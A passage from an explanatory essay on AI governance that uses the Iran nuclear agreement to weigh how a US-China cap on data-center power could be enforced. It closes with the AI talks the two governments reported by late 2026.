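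The Arms Control Association has the better case on the narrower question of whether the limits restrained enrichment. Inspectors could count the centrifuges and weigh the uranium, and Iran stayed within the main limits for more than a year after losing most of the benefits it got in return. The uranium enriched to 60%, the thousands of newer centrifuges and the gaps in monitoring all came after the United States withdrew.

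The strikes are weak evidence for the other side. They damaged Iran's enrichment plants far more than any agreement had required, but they also ended the inspections, so the IAEA can no longer verify what happened to 440.9 kg of uranium that it used to check regularly. Richard Nephew notes in Foreign Affairs that few analysts accepted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" the program, and that it was very uncertain whether Iran still had working centrifuges. Other governments knew before the strikes that Iran was close to a bomb, but they no longer know how close it is.

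Even if the agreement worked until the United States left, it had been in force for less than 28 months when Trump withdrew, under a quarter of the ten years planned for the centrifuge limit. A limit that one election can end is fragile, however well inspectors can measure it. The critics are also right that the limits were due to loosen even if everyone had complied. By the end of year 13, breakout time would have fallen to about four months, roughly what Sharp expects the 2015 limits would give today.

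Nobody can know whether Iran would have kept to the limits until 2026 if the United States had stayed in the agreement. Iran's patience in 2018 and 2019 suggests that it wanted the agreement to survive, though it may only have been waiting to see whether Europe would make up for the lost trade.

### An AI limit with no outside enforcer

The six powers could offer Iran trade, threaten it with sanctions and, in the end, bomb it. If the United States and China agreed to cap data-center power, no third party could use trade, sanctions or force on either country with much effect.

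The Security Council could not help enforce a cap between the United States and China, because both have a veto there. They could try to copy snapback by agreeing in advance to a penalty that neither could block. But other countries would have to impose the penalty, and they would hurt themselves badly by cutting off trade with either one. Force is even less realistic because both countries have nuclear weapons, even though data centers are easier to hit than an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

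Each side would therefore have to rely on its own threat to start building again. In one way, this arrangement is sturdier than Iran's. Iran gave up centrifuges in return for trade, and Trump could cancel the trade without immediately losing the limits, which Iran went on observing for more than a year. Under a mutual cap, each country limits itself in return for the other doing the same, so a country that leaves should expect the other to abandon its limits at once. The threat works only if both countries fear the race more than they want to win it, because a government confident of winning would lose little by leaving.

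Unlike the Iran agreement, a plain power cap would not restrict research. If the cap ended, developers could use years of algorithmic improvements in their first large training run.

Companies could also keep buying chips and store them, since a power cap applies only to chips that are switched on. The Iran agreement dealt with the same problem by putting surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring and restricting the manufacture of new ones. Stored chips would lose some of their value as newer ones became more efficient, but they would still add to the computing power a country could use on the day it left the agreement.

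The country would also need a power supply for the chips. Building new power plants and grid connections takes years, which is one argument for limiting power rather than chips alone. But a government that wanted to move quickly could take over cryptocurrency mines or ordinary data centers that are already connected to the grid. It would have to refit their cooling, though that would probably be quicker than building from scratch.

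Under a cap on data-center power, other governments might have very little time to react. Iran enriched uranium to 60% almost three years after the American withdrawal, and it announced most of its steps. A gigawatt data center running legally under the cap could finish a very large training run in about a week.

### What the United States and China had agreed by late 2026

The United States and China had begun to talk about advanced AI but had announced no limit on computing, chips or power. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026).

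Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

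Just before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are a kind of limit, but the United States imposed them on a rival and can change them at will. They are closer to what Dodge and Hochberg want than to anything Wenger or Scher and colleagues propose.

A power cap would need much more than the two governments have discussed in public. Iran and the six powers took 20 months just to get from their interim deal to a final text.
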